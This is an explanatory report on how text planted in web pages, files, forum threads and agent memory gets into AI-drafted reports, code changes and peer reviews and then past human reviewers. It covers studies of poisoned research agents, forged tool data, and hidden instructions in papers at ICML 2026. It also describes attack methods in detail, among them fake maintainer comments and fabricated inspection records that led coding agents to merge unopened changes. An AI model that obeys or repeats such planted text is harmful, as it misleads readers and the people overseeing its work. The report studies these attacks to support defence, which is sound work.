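# How text planted in an AI agent's sources passes human review and gets published

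## Untrusted text, AI drafts and human review

AI systems now draft a good share of what people publish, including market reports, code changes and peer reviews of scientific papers. They look things up as they write, often on pages that strangers can edit, and a person usually checks the draft before publication. Sometimes an outsider plants text in those pages for an AI system to find, the text ends up in the draft, and the person checking it approves it.

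In an imagined case, a magazine editor asks an AI system for a report on antivirus software for home users. The system runs a few dozen searches and opens the results, including a long forum thread where, a month earlier, someone added two sentences praising a little-known product. The draft shortlists that product and cites the thread. The editor tightens the introduction, checks a couple of prices, finds the shortlist reasonable and approves the report. Readers who trust the magazine now see a recommendation that came from someone selling the product.

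Researchers at Cornell have shown that planted text can reach an AI agent's draft. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examines systems that answer a question by running many web searches and writing a long report with citations. On common topics, including finance, medicine and product recommendations, the reports repeatedly drew on the same user-written pages, on platforms such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Adding a short text to one such page could get the systems to cite it and promote whatever the attacker chose, across many user questions. The attacker did not need to know how users would word their questions. Antivirus software was among the topics tested. The experiments did not test whether a human editor would remove the planted material before publication.

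### One stream of text

Such a system is usually called an *agent*, a word whose meaning took a while to settle. Willison (2025) gathered 211 definitions from people on Twitter and, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, chose this one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind chatbots. It takes a text and predicts what comes next, one small piece (a token) at a time. In the loop, the model requests an action such as a web search, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there until it reaches a stopping point. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives a stricter definition: an agent takes in material from its environment, keeps track of its state over many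 turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents.

The loop matters for planted text because the agent chooses what to read, whereas someone who pastes a document into a chatbot has at least chosen the document. Each round of the loop brings in more text that neither the agent's user nor its operator wrote.

The model receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of every page the agent opens as one sequence of text, which it then continues. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters a database command where a website expects ordinary data, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the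 command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because there is "only ever 'next token'".

The telephone network once had the same flaw. It carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. The fix, described in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024), was to move the control signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Nobody has yet found an equivalent fix for language models.

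Developers use tags to mark which text came from the user and which came from a tool, and they train models to give the user's words more authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these tags as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report an experiment that helps explain why. They trained small classifiers to read, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each piece of text. They used identical passages wrapped in different tags as training examples, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags.

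Ye and colleagues then tried the classifiers on a conversation about gardening that included some of the model's own reasoning. With the correct tags in place, the reasoning passages registered as reasoning at 85 percent on average. The figure was 83 percent with every tag removed, and 85 percent when the entire conversation was wrapped in tags marking it as the user's words. The style of the passages determined the result, and the tags had hardly any effect. In other models too, text written the way users write registered mostly as user text, even inside a tag for tool output. A model may therefore treat a sentence on a web page as a request if it is phrased like one.

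*Indirect prompt injection* places instructions in material an AI system will read, so that the system follows them instead of, or as well as, its user's. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV tells the recruiter's AI system to approve it, in *hidden text* that a program can read in the file but the normal display does not show to a person. The attacker never interacts with the model directly, whereas in *direct* injection the attacker types to it. According to Rijo's trade-press history in *Explaining prompt injection* (2026), a security company reported the basic flaw to OpenAI in May 2022, the flaw got its name that September, and in February 2023 Kai Greshake and five co-authors showed that instructions planted in retrieved content could compromise applications the attacker had never accessed directly.

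Early attacks could be as simple as writing instructions to AI agents into a Wikipedia article, and models would often follow them, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Models have since become harder to fool this way, and successful attacks increasingly resemble the persuasion that con artists use on people. In one example from 2025, an email disguised as routine office follow-up worked half the time in testing.

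Injection is only part of the problem. The two sentences in the forum thread contained praise but no instructions. The wider term, *planted text*, covers words, claims, instructions or code that a third party put in a source so that an AI system would act on them or repeat them.

### Four conditions

The case of the antivirus report has four features that together define the subject:

1. A third party planted the text.
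2. The agent read it during a task.
3. It shaped the draft.
4. A person with the power to stop the draft let it through.

A third party is anyone other than the agent's user or operator. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it almost the same way, as someone who is neither the user nor the AI. The *draft* is whatever the agent hands over for approval, which may be prose, a summary, a review or a code change. The *reviewer* is the person who can change or stop the draft. For a pull request (a proposed change to a software project), that is the maintainer who accepts or rejects it. In scientific peer review, it is the referee who submits the review, even if an agent wrote most of it.

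"Shaped" is the hardest term to define. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) say untrusted text has passed into an output if it helped cause that output, either because pieces of the text reappear there, perhaps reworded, or because it steered the agent's decision without leaving any words behind. To test for steering, they propose replacing the suspect text with something neutral, running the task again, and checking whether the agent still does the same thing. This test carries over well to drafts.

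But causation alone is too broad a test, because a draft that quotes the forum thread to warn readers about it would also have come out differently without the thread. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), an experiment that fed research agents fabricated files, uses a stricter test for claims. It counts a report as adopting a false claim only if the report's own conclusion, recommendation or summary presents the claim as true or as the best-supported answer. Quoting the claim, contrasting it with other evidence or refuting it does not count. The sensible definition of "shaped" combines both tests, so that planted text shaped a draft if it changed the draft in the way the planter wanted.

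### What gets laundered

People often call this *laundering*, by analogy with money laundering. The term was applied to human propaganda long before AI agents existed. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, defines information laundering as a process in which a network of intermediaries makes false information look legitimate by gradually distorting it and obscuring its source. The German cases the centre studied involved 18 actors on average. An AI agent and one busy editor can do the same thing unintentionally in an afternoon.

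The identity of the source disappears. "Someone on a forum likes this product" becomes "users recommend this product", and then an entry on a magazine's shortlist. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, divides this process into two steps. The first is provenance loss, in which information about a statement's origin is lost (*provenance* is the record of where a piece of text came from and what was done to it). Then the statement appears to carry more authority than its origin would justify. The claim itself may survive both steps intact, but later readers cannot tell what kind of claim it was.

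Laundering can be far more common than visible harm. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that condense what they have read into notes for later use. In one test with a small model, only 8.3 percent of attacks produced the unwanted action, but the laundering rate was 99 percent. Counting only immediate misbehaviour would have made that agent look fairly safe.

Citations offer limited protection against planted text. The antivirus draft cited the thread, and an editor who clicked through would have found a real page with the praise on it. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), another survey, points out that readers are supposed to use citations to verify claims, but citing a poisoned page lends it credibility instead.

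### Hard cases

If the magazine had let its agent post straight to the website, the same sentences would have reached the same readers, but the case would fall outside the definition because no reviewer let them through. Such cases are excluded because they can't show whether human review works. A case where an editor approves a draft without reading it still counts, because the condition is that a person has the power to stop the draft. The editor can also be held accountable for the result, and Willison considers accountability the one thing an agent cannot supply.

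If an agent attributes a quotation to a security expert who never said it, and the quotation appears on no page the agent opened, then the agent invented it and nobody planted it. Errors like this are common. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports on four agents that each wrote 360 memos with no attacker involved. Checking refuted fewer than 2 percent of each agent's claims, but because a memo contains many claims, between 37 and 41 percent of the memos had at least one that was refuted.

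A reviewer often can't tell whether the agent invented part of a draft or took it from planted text. *Security of Deep Research Agents* gives the example of a citation that won't open. The agent may have made it up, the page's owner may have deleted it, or the page may have shown the agent something it doesn't show to people. To tell which happened, the reviewer needs a record of what the agent read, which the draft doesn't contain.

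The borderline case is a false claim on a page written for human readers, which could be an honest mistake or ordinary propaganda from before anyone used agents. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) contains 100 scenarios built around this sort of material. In one, every page gives 1204 as the founding year of Veramoor, a fictional place, and all the pages trace back to a single anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. Seven of the twelve models tested presented such claims as established fact in 29 to 96 percent of the scenarios. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in 5 percent or fewer, so stronger models can avoid this error, at least when the text they read shows that the original source is weak.

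The more troubling result is that GPT-4o's summaries often failed to convey weak sourcing that the model could identify. Asked directly, GPT-4o correctly marked 97 of the 100 cases as weakly sourced. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict to the summary reduced that number to 3.

The guess about Veramoor is not planted text in the strict sense, because its author was not aiming at an AI system. If someone had posted the same sentence last month for agents to pick up, it would count as planted text, and a reader could not tell the difference from the wording. OpenAI similarly observes that, for filters that screen incoming text, detecting a well-made attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A count of attacks should probably leave out such claims unless there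 is evidence of intent, but a test of defences has good reason to include them because they reach publication in the same way.

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes false claims placed in parts of office documents that the default view does not display, so that the model reports something the human reviewer never saw. Hidden text like this was presumably not written for people, which makes its intended audience easier to identify than that of visible text.

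Last, a planted instruction may change only what the draft leaves out. If the text in the forum thread had led the agent to omit a rival product, the draft would contain none of the planter's words, and every sentence in it might be true and properly cited. The case would still qualify, because the planted text changed the draft in the way the planter wanted.

Tests of shopping agents have shown a similar problem. Rijo describes StakeBench, a June 2026 benchmark that ran 3,168 adversarial trials on two web agents, in which indirect injection succeeded about 42 to 68 percent of the time. In one reported type of failure, the shopper still gets an acceptable recommendation while a competing seller quietly loses out. Omissions are also the hardest thing for a reviewer to catch. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* makes this point about the related problem of software that skips parts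 of a document, where nothing in the model's answer points to the missing content. Likewise, an editor can check every line of the antivirus report without finding anything to object to.

### A model with three factors

Planted text has to get past three points before it is in print, and a short formula keeps them apart:

P(published) = P(read) × P(carried into the draft | read) × P(passed | carried)

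P stands for probability and the vertical bar for "given that". P(read) is the chance that the agent opens the planted text during a task. The middle factor is the chance that the text, once read, shapes the draft, and the last is the chance that the reviewer then lets it through. The three factors can be multiplied even if the events are not independent, because each factor after the first is conditional on the earlier steps.

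Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent opens the doctored thread in 20 percent of its reports on antivirus software, the thread's praise gets into 30 percent of those drafts, and editors pass half of the drafts that contain it. Then P(published) is 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.03, or 30 reports per thousand. Halving any one of the three factors halves the result to 0.015, or 15 reports per thousand. Halving all three reduces it to fewer than 4 per thousand.

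To halve the number of planted items that get past review, an editor who stops 50 percent of them has to stop 75 percent, and one who stops 90 percent has to stop 95 percent.

Reducing some of the factors has much bigger drawbacks than reducing others. If the agent refused to read user-written pages, P(read) for the forum thread would be zero. The Cornell researchers tried this, and it blocked their attack but made the reports worse, because those pages contain much of what people want to know about restaurants and software.

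The middle factor should be measured separately because a model can read an injection without obeying it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, gave two models 2,000 injected texts each and counted a success only when the response visibly followed the injected instruction. Quoting the injection or warning about it did not count. One model complied 800 times (40 percent) and the other 569 times (28 percent). These shares do not indicate everyday rates, since the set included attacks that had been strengthened until they worked. Even with those attacks included, most injections failed against both models.

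A defence aimed at one factor can also change another. With the same invented numbers, suppose that half of the planted passages reaching the drafts are clumsy and editors always catch them, while the other half are subtle and editors always miss them. This gives the same 50 percent pass rate as before. If a filter then removes exactly the clumsy passages before the agent writes, the middle factor drops from 0.30 to 0.15. But the pass rate rises from 0.50 to 1, because only the subtle planted passages still reach the editor. The product is 0.20 × 0.15 × 1 = 0.03, so the magazine publishes as much planted text as it did without the filter.

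## How planted text survives the model's rewriting

How likely planted text is to shape a draft depends on what the model does with it. Models rarely copy what they read, and instead condense, reword and merge it. Cai and colleagues sort the possible results into three classes, using two terms from software security. A *source* is any tool that may return text a stranger wrote, such as a web search, and a *sink* is any tool call with consequences, such as sending an email or, in the case of a draft, publishing it.

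### Three routes into a draft

*Explicit content propagation* means that a fragment of the source appears in the output, either word for word or reworded with its meaning intact. For example, an agent drafting a guide to day trips might open a museum's visitor page where the café owner has added a line about serving the best scones in the county. If the guide then recommends the museum "and its much-loved café", it is passing on the owner's recommendation in different words.

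In *implicit control influence*, planted text changes a decision the agent makes, but none of its wording appears in the output. For example, a tourist-board page might advise that any good guide to the region opens with the coast. The agent then puts the coast chapter first but takes every sentence in it from other sources. An editor who compared the guide with the tourist-board page would find no shared wording.

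The test for steering is to rerun the agent with neutral text in place of the source. This works better for an agent that sends emails than for one that writes reports. A report draws on everything the agent read, so replacing almost any page will change something, and even two runs on identical pages can differ. For prose, the tester has to decide in advance which change to look for, such as whether the report still puts the coast first, and repeat the run enough times to distinguish that change from random variation.

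In *asynchronous provenance reuse*, the agent saves information to its memory and uses it in a later session. For example, in March the agent saves a note that the museum café is much loved. In June another editor asks it for a piece on rainy afternoons, and it consults its notes and recommends the café. In a test case from Cai and colleagues, an agent stored a confidential revenue forecast and put the figure into an operations report three days later. The log of the later session begins with the agent opening its own notes, which looks ordinary, and doesn't include the original document.

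Cai and colleagues present these as three parallel classes, but the last one is about timing. The café note carries over as content, and a stored tip about chapter order would carry over as a decision. NeuroTaint, the detection system they built on these definitions, likewise restores the link to the original source and then looks for surviving content or a changed decision. For an editor, this means a log of what the agent read today won't show the source of a sentence that came from notes it saved earlier.

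### What paraphrase takes away

Readers can often spot text written by strangers because of a sales pitch in the middle of a manual, a sudden change of tone or a sentence that doesn't belong. Rewriting removes these clues because the model puts everything into the same even style. Cai and colleagues give an example in which the model turns a planted instruction to copy all mail to an outside address into advice that copying "the archiving service" is best practice. The model added the appeal to best practice itself, which makes the stranger's instruction read like professional advice.

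Rewriting removes the wording that would let an editor trace planted text to its source. One test scenario uses GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent that summarises each page it opens and then writes a memo from the summaries. One page contains a hidden request to work a confidential patient note into the memo. The text is rewritten twice, and no exact string from the page survives. An editor who searched the web for a suspicious sentence from the memo would find nothing, and a keyword filter run over the finished memo would fail for the same reason. The planted text in this scenario included a request for rewording, but an agent that summarises rewords everything it reads.

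Names and numbers are harder to paraphrase than other text. The revenue figure in the operations report and the outside address in the mail example were both unchanged. A model can reword a sentence praising a product, but it has to keep the product's name for the sentence to make its point, and the name is usually what the planter cares about. So an editor is probably better off checking where each name, figure and link in a draft came from than looking for sentences that sound wrong. This check won't help with the coast chapter, where there is nothing to trace.

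### Instructions and claims

A *planted instruction* tells the model to do something. It works if the model treats text from a web page as though the user or operator had written it. Developers can train models not to make this mistake.

A *planted claim* is a statement placed in a source. An agent that repeats one may not be wrongly obeying an order, because the user asked it to read pages and report what they say. The line about the scones is a planted claim, so a model could ignore every order it finds online and still pass that line on to its readers.

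*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes something in between, in which false data is disguised as data the agent has good reason to trust. A tool's results mix data supplied by the system, such as an email sender's address or a commenter's name and role on a discussion site, with text that can say anything its writer likes, such as the body of the email or comment. Agents rely on the system-supplied data to decide how far to trust the rest.

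Write I for the agent's instructions, T for trusted data, U for untrusted data and A for the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. A planted instruction succeeds when

output(I, T, U + A) ≈ output(I + A, T, U)

so that the model behaves as if A were one of its instructions. Agent data injection succeeds when

output(I, T, U + A) ≈ output(I, T + A, U)

so that the model behaves as if the trusted system had supplied A. A plain planted claim needs neither shift. A stays in U, the model takes it for an outsider's text, and the claim gets into the draft anyway. Choi and colleagues draw the same line when they set their attack apart from an experiment by Zhang and others, who hid invented work experience in résumés. The screening model there read the additions as part of the résumé, which is what they were.

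The forgery works because trusted and untrusted data reach the model in one stream, with punctuation marking where each record and field begins. An ordinary program applies exact rules to that punctuation, but a language model estimates the structure from how the text looks. If an attacker formats part of a comment to look like a second comment, under any name they choose, the model may read it as two. The imitation doesn't have to be accurate. GPT-5.2 accepted versions with the wrong punctuation in 36 to 43 percent of tests, though no ordinary program would have recognised some of those versions.

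In a draft, the result is a false attribution. Some of the test questions asked who had written the first comment in a thread. Across all the questions about data in JSON, a common format for tool results, six models from the second half of 2025 gave the attacker's answer 31 to 43 percent of the time. If an agent writes "the project's maintainer recommends" on this basis, the forged attribution is the part of the sentence that most reassures a reader.

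Choi and colleagues also tried the attack on three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They planted a comment that appeared to come from a project maintainer and asked each agent to apply the maintainer's fix. The agents asked the user's permission before running the command, but the on-screen explanation attributed the fix to the maintainer because the model had read the thread that way. In another demonstration, a pull request's description contained a fake record of the agent inspecting harmless code. The agents merged the real change without opening it, and the explanation shown with the approval request again made the merge look safe. A developer could have caught this by checking the pull request outside the agent, but the developer had delegated that work to the agent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reported flaws.

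Filters that look for commands miss forged data because it contains no commands. With GPT-5.2 as the agent and no added defences, 0.2 percent of 935 planted instructions succeeded, compared with 49.1 percent of 108 forged-data attacks. The filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the instructions and none of the forged-data attacks.

Checking the agent's behaviour hardly worked better. A tool called AlignmentCheck checks whether an agent's actions still fit the user's request. After a forgery they generally do, because the user wanted the maintainer's fix and the agent is applying what it takes to be that fix. The tool let 94 of the 108 attacks through and referred 14 to a human. Only one of those 14 alerts correctly identified the planted data. The other 13 gave unrelated reasons, so the person would have looked in the wrong place.

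Another defence adds an unguessable code to the names of the genuine fields. When the models had to read a particular field in JSON data, this cut the forgeries' success rate to 3 percent or less, but in the full agent test 28.7 percent of them still worked. Those forgeries added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in a transaction history that the agent was adding up. The agent included the item in the total even though it lacked the right code.

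### Two versions of one document

Hidden text reaches the model because software often extracts text from a file instead of reading what the screen shows. Even a careful human reader can therefore miss text that the model receives.

This undermines citation checking, one of a reviewer's best habits. An editor who follows a citation to its source finds a harmless page and will probably trust the draft more as a result.

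Hidden text can contain instructions or claims. The request to include the patient note was a hidden instruction, and the invented experience in the résumés was a hidden claim. The forum praise for the antivirus product was also a claim, but it was visible.

The direct remedy is to give the model only what a person would see. The browser agents that Choi and colleagues examined already do this with a page-reading tool, which follows fixed rules to remove code and invisible content before the model receives the page. These rules don't depend on what a passage means, so they work equally well on hidden instructions and hidden claims. They also force planters to use visible text, which the page's owner, moderators and other readers have a chance to notice. But an agent may need some content that most people don't see, such as image descriptions for blind readers and sections that a visitor must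 click to open, so somebody has to decide what counts as visible.

Removing invisible content does nothing about text that everyone can see. Three agents whose page readers did this (Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser) were still misled by an ordinary, visible product review. Once the page readers had converted the page to text, part of the review looked like one of the page's buttons, and the agents clicked where the attacker wanted. The forum praise and the guessed founding date of Veramoor would also pass through these page readers unchanged.

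Cleaning the visible text can also work against forged data, but it makes the models less accurate. When Choi and colleagues removed the punctuation that makes the forgeries work, the success rate on JSON data fell to between 0 and 3 percent. The models' accuracy on ordinary questions also fell, from 81–85 percent to 68–72 percent, because web addresses and file paths use the same characters. Plain claims have no comparable feature to remove, since false praise can use exactly the same words as honest praise.

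### How often models comply

The largest public test of planted instructions is a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts (3.2 percent) succeeded. An attack generally counted as a success only if it also left nothing suspicious in the agent's final answer to the user.

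The models, most of them from 2025, varied widely. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5 percent of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 1.0 percent, Kimi K2 in 4.8 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5 percent. General ability correlated only weakly with the failure rate, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a hard science test, yet Gemini failed nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how each developer trains its models.

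Success rates also varied with the kind of work the agent did. Attacks succeeded in 4.82 percent of attempts on agents using tools such as email and shopping services, 3.13 percent on agents operating a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.51 percent on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger editing a web page normally would not have that information.

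Newer models generally resist these attacks much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for 1,810 attacks selected from the 2026 rounds of the same competition. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, against 27.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, that would mean a success rate of about 0.6 percent per attempt if every scenario were equally hard, and the average would be higher if the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. The figure for repeated attempts is more relevant to text on a public page, because each visit by an agent is another attempt.

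The Decoder reports that the attack success rate on Gray Swan's test after 15 attempts was 5.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic and OpenAI may have used different sets of attacks, so these rates can't be used to rank Claude against GPT.

How safe a model looks can depend on where it is used. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time.

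| Model | Setting | What the rate counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition, all settings | Share of attempts | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Competition, all settings | Share of attempts | 8.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding | Any success in 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Any success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
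| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Any success in 200 attempts | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, tools and computer use | Any success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tools and computer use | Any success in 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | Success after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Attack success rate | 0% | The Decoder |

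Some of these rates reflect a model's safeguards as well as the model itself. The GPT-6 Astra result comes from a version with safeguards switched on. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 as users get it, with a safety classifier that can block a request and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An organisation that builds its own agent on either model without those safeguards may see different results.

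Developers have made more progress against direct attacks, which users type in themselves, than against indirect ones, which arrive in text from third parties. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05 percent of direct attacks and 3.77 percent of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. GPT-6 Astra has since narrowed the gap, resisting 99.79 percent of the indirect attacks in OpenAI's own test. But *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, contains successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4, during long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

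Most of these tests count harmful actions, such as leaking data or making a payment. They are much weaker evidence of whether a model will repeat a stranger's claim in a report. GPT-5.2, for example, obeyed almost none of the planted instructions but accepted about half of the forged data.

An attack's success rate can also be low because the agent never reached the planted text. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) placed instructions at different points in an agent's reading across 20 scenarios. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time in the first tool result, 20 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third. But in 13 of the 20 runs at each of the later two positions, the agent finished its task before reaching the text. When it did read the text, it obeyed in 12 of 18 runs at the first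 position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. Much of the drop therefore comes from a lower chance that the agent reads the text, P(read), and the last two samples are too small to show whether later text is less persuasive. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed at any position, partly because it resisted the instructions and partly because it used its tools so sparingly that it often didn't encounter them.

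## Planted phrases in peer reviews at ICML 2026

In early 2026, the organisers of ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hid text in the papers they sent out for peer review. The text was an instruction for any language model reading the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers then searched the submitted reviews and found both phrases in roughly 1,800 of them. This is the largest measured case of planted text getting past human reviewers and into submitted documents.

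The ICML case has all four features of the antivirus case. The organisers were a third party, neither the reviewer who used the model nor the company that ran it. The model read their text, and the draft changed in the way they wanted. Then a reviewer who could have deleted the phrases submitted the review with both in it. The main difference is that a reviewer, not an agent, decided to open the file, so P(read) here depends on how many reviewers gave the paper to a model.

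### The rules and the trap

ICML 2026 received 24,661 papers and had about 17,900 reviewers, each working under one of two policies on language models. The stricter policy banned them at every stage. The permissive one let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and its background and to polish text they had written themselves, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Both policies made reviewers responsible for every word they submitted, whatever tools they had used. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), who ran the conference, describe the planted-phrase test in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. They write that everyone under the ban had either asked for it or agreed to accept either policy.

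For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of about 170,000. The chance of drawing a given pair in a given order is

1 / 170,000² = 1 / 28,900,000,000

or about 1 in 29 billion. A review can contain the two phrases in either order, which doubles the chance to about 1 in 14 billion. That is still below the one in ten billion that the organisers quote.

The organisers put the chance of even one false flag among the about 53,000 reviews submitted under the ban at 0.0001. This is much higher than 53,000 times the chance for a single pair, probably because people use some of the listed phrases without any prompting. If every review happened to contain eight of the phrases, each would contain 28 pairs, and 53,000 × 28 / 14.45 billion is almost exactly 0.0001. A person also checked each flagged review, in case the reviewer had quoted the phrases only to report the hidden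 instruction.

### Why the organisers chose at random

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which starts from two weaknesses of ordinary AI-text detectors. They do not reliably distinguish a review that a model wrote from one that a model only polished. They also rely on style, so a person who naturally writes a bit like a chatbot may be falsely accused repeatedly.

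Random choice removes style from the question. Suppose the list has N phrases and a person, writing without AI, happens to use k of them. The organisers' choice had nothing to do with that person's writing, so the chance that the review contains the planted phrase is

P(false flag) = k / N

The reviewer's habits can raise k, but a long list keeps the result small. The organisers can also choose not to flag any review where k is too high.

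Rao and colleagues tried several kinds of phrase, and the most successful was an invented citation made of a common surname and a year. With 9,999 surnames and 11 years, there were 109,989 possible citations. They searched for these in 10,022 reviews from a 2021 conference, before ChatGPT existed, and found about 320 coincidental matches, or 0.032 per review. Each match had a 1 in 109,989 chance of being the citation planted in the reviewed paper, so the chance of even one false flag across all the reviews was at most 320 / 109,989, or about 0.3 percent.

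The Bonferroni correction, the usual statistical adjustment for running many tests, fails here because it divides the permitted risk equally among the reviews. With a permitted risk of 5 percent, each review could contain at most 0.05 × 109,989 / 10,022 = 0.55 of a listed citation. No review can contain half a citation, so the test could never flag anyone. Rao and colleagues instead add up the coincidences across all the reviews. If there are too many, they set aside the worst-affected reviews or phrases before looking at which phrase each paper carried.

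The test mixed about 38,000 real reviews, which had no planted phrases, with AI-written reviews that had them. The procedure made no false accusations. It caught between 92 and 100 percent of the AI-written reviews that contained a planted citation, depending on how strict it was. It caught almost nothing when the planted phrases were rare technical terms, because ordinary reviews contained four or five of the listed terms on average.

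When a second model paraphrased the review, the invented citation survived 94 to 100 percent of the time, but a planted opening, such as a stock five-word start to the first sentence, never did. This fits a pattern in which models reword sentences freely but tend to keep names and numbers.

ICML chose ordinary phrases over invented citations, and its organisers wanted an influence subtle enough for a reviewer to overlook. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, another large AI conference, repeated the test a few months later with stock phrases such as "The claims of the paper". These phrases make no claim about the paper that a reviewer could check and find false, and they don't raise or lower its score. But they are probably easier to lose than a citation, since any rewording can remove them.

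### What the search found

Under the ban, 795 reviews, or about 1.5 percent, contained both phrases. The organisers deleted these reviews, which came from 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Fifty-one people had the phrases in more than half of their reviews, and the organisers deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool.

ICML requires many authors to review other people's papers in return for submitting their own. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing under this arrangement. As a penalty, the organisers rejected the 497 papers tied to these reviewers, about 2 percent of all submissions.

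The same search flagged roughly 990 of some 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, or about 2.9 percent. The organisers took no action on those. ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so some of the planted phrases are presumably now public.

After reviewing ended, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran an anonymous survey of ICML 2026's reviewers and other officials. They received 1,486 responses and published the results in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*.

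| | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews submitted | about 53,000 | about 34,000 |
| Reviews containing both phrases | 795 (1.5%) | about 990 (2.9%) |
| Surveyed reviewers who reported any AI use | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Surveyed reviewers who reported a forbidden use | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Consequence of a flag | Review deleted, 497 papers rejected | None |

In the banned group, the share of reviewers who admitted using AI is 15 times the share of reviews that the search flagged. Some of these reviewers may have used AI in ways that would not put the phrases in a review, so the gap does not show that they found the phrases and removed them. Across the whole survey, the most common uses of AI were polishing the reviewer's own text, understanding the paper and looking into related work. A reviewer who asks a model to explain a theorem, for example, gets an explanation rather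 than a review containing the phrases. Reviewers could also have avoided the trap deliberately, since news of it was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the trap may catch only the most careless cases, in which someone uploads the paper and pastes the answer straight into the form.

The survey also left out people who had been caught breaking the ban, so 22.5 percent is the admitted rate among those who weren't caught. The respondents were probably more conscientious than average. Reviewers with the conference's top award made up 41 percent of those who answered the question about awards, compared with 25 percent of all reviewers. Reweighting for this barely changed the result.

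### The missing denominator

ICML knows how many submitted reviews contained both phrases, but nobody knows how many drafts contained them before reviewers started editing. Without that number, nobody can work out how often reviewers miss planted text. The permissive group's 2.9 percent could mean that 3 percent of drafts had the phrases and nearly every reviewer left them in, or that 30 percent had them and nine in ten of those reviewers took them out.

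A rough estimate is possible for the permissive group. In the survey, 69 of its 425 reviewers, or 16.2 percent, said they had used AI to draft an outline or parts of a review. (The 425 include the few who didn't use AI at all.) In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time. Taking 80 percent as the figure, the share of drafts with the phrases would be 0.162 × 0.80, or about 13 percent. Since 2.9 percent of the submitted reviews had them, the share that survived editing would be

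0.029 / 0.130 ≈ 0.22

so reviewers would have left both phrases in about 22 percent of the drafts that contained them.

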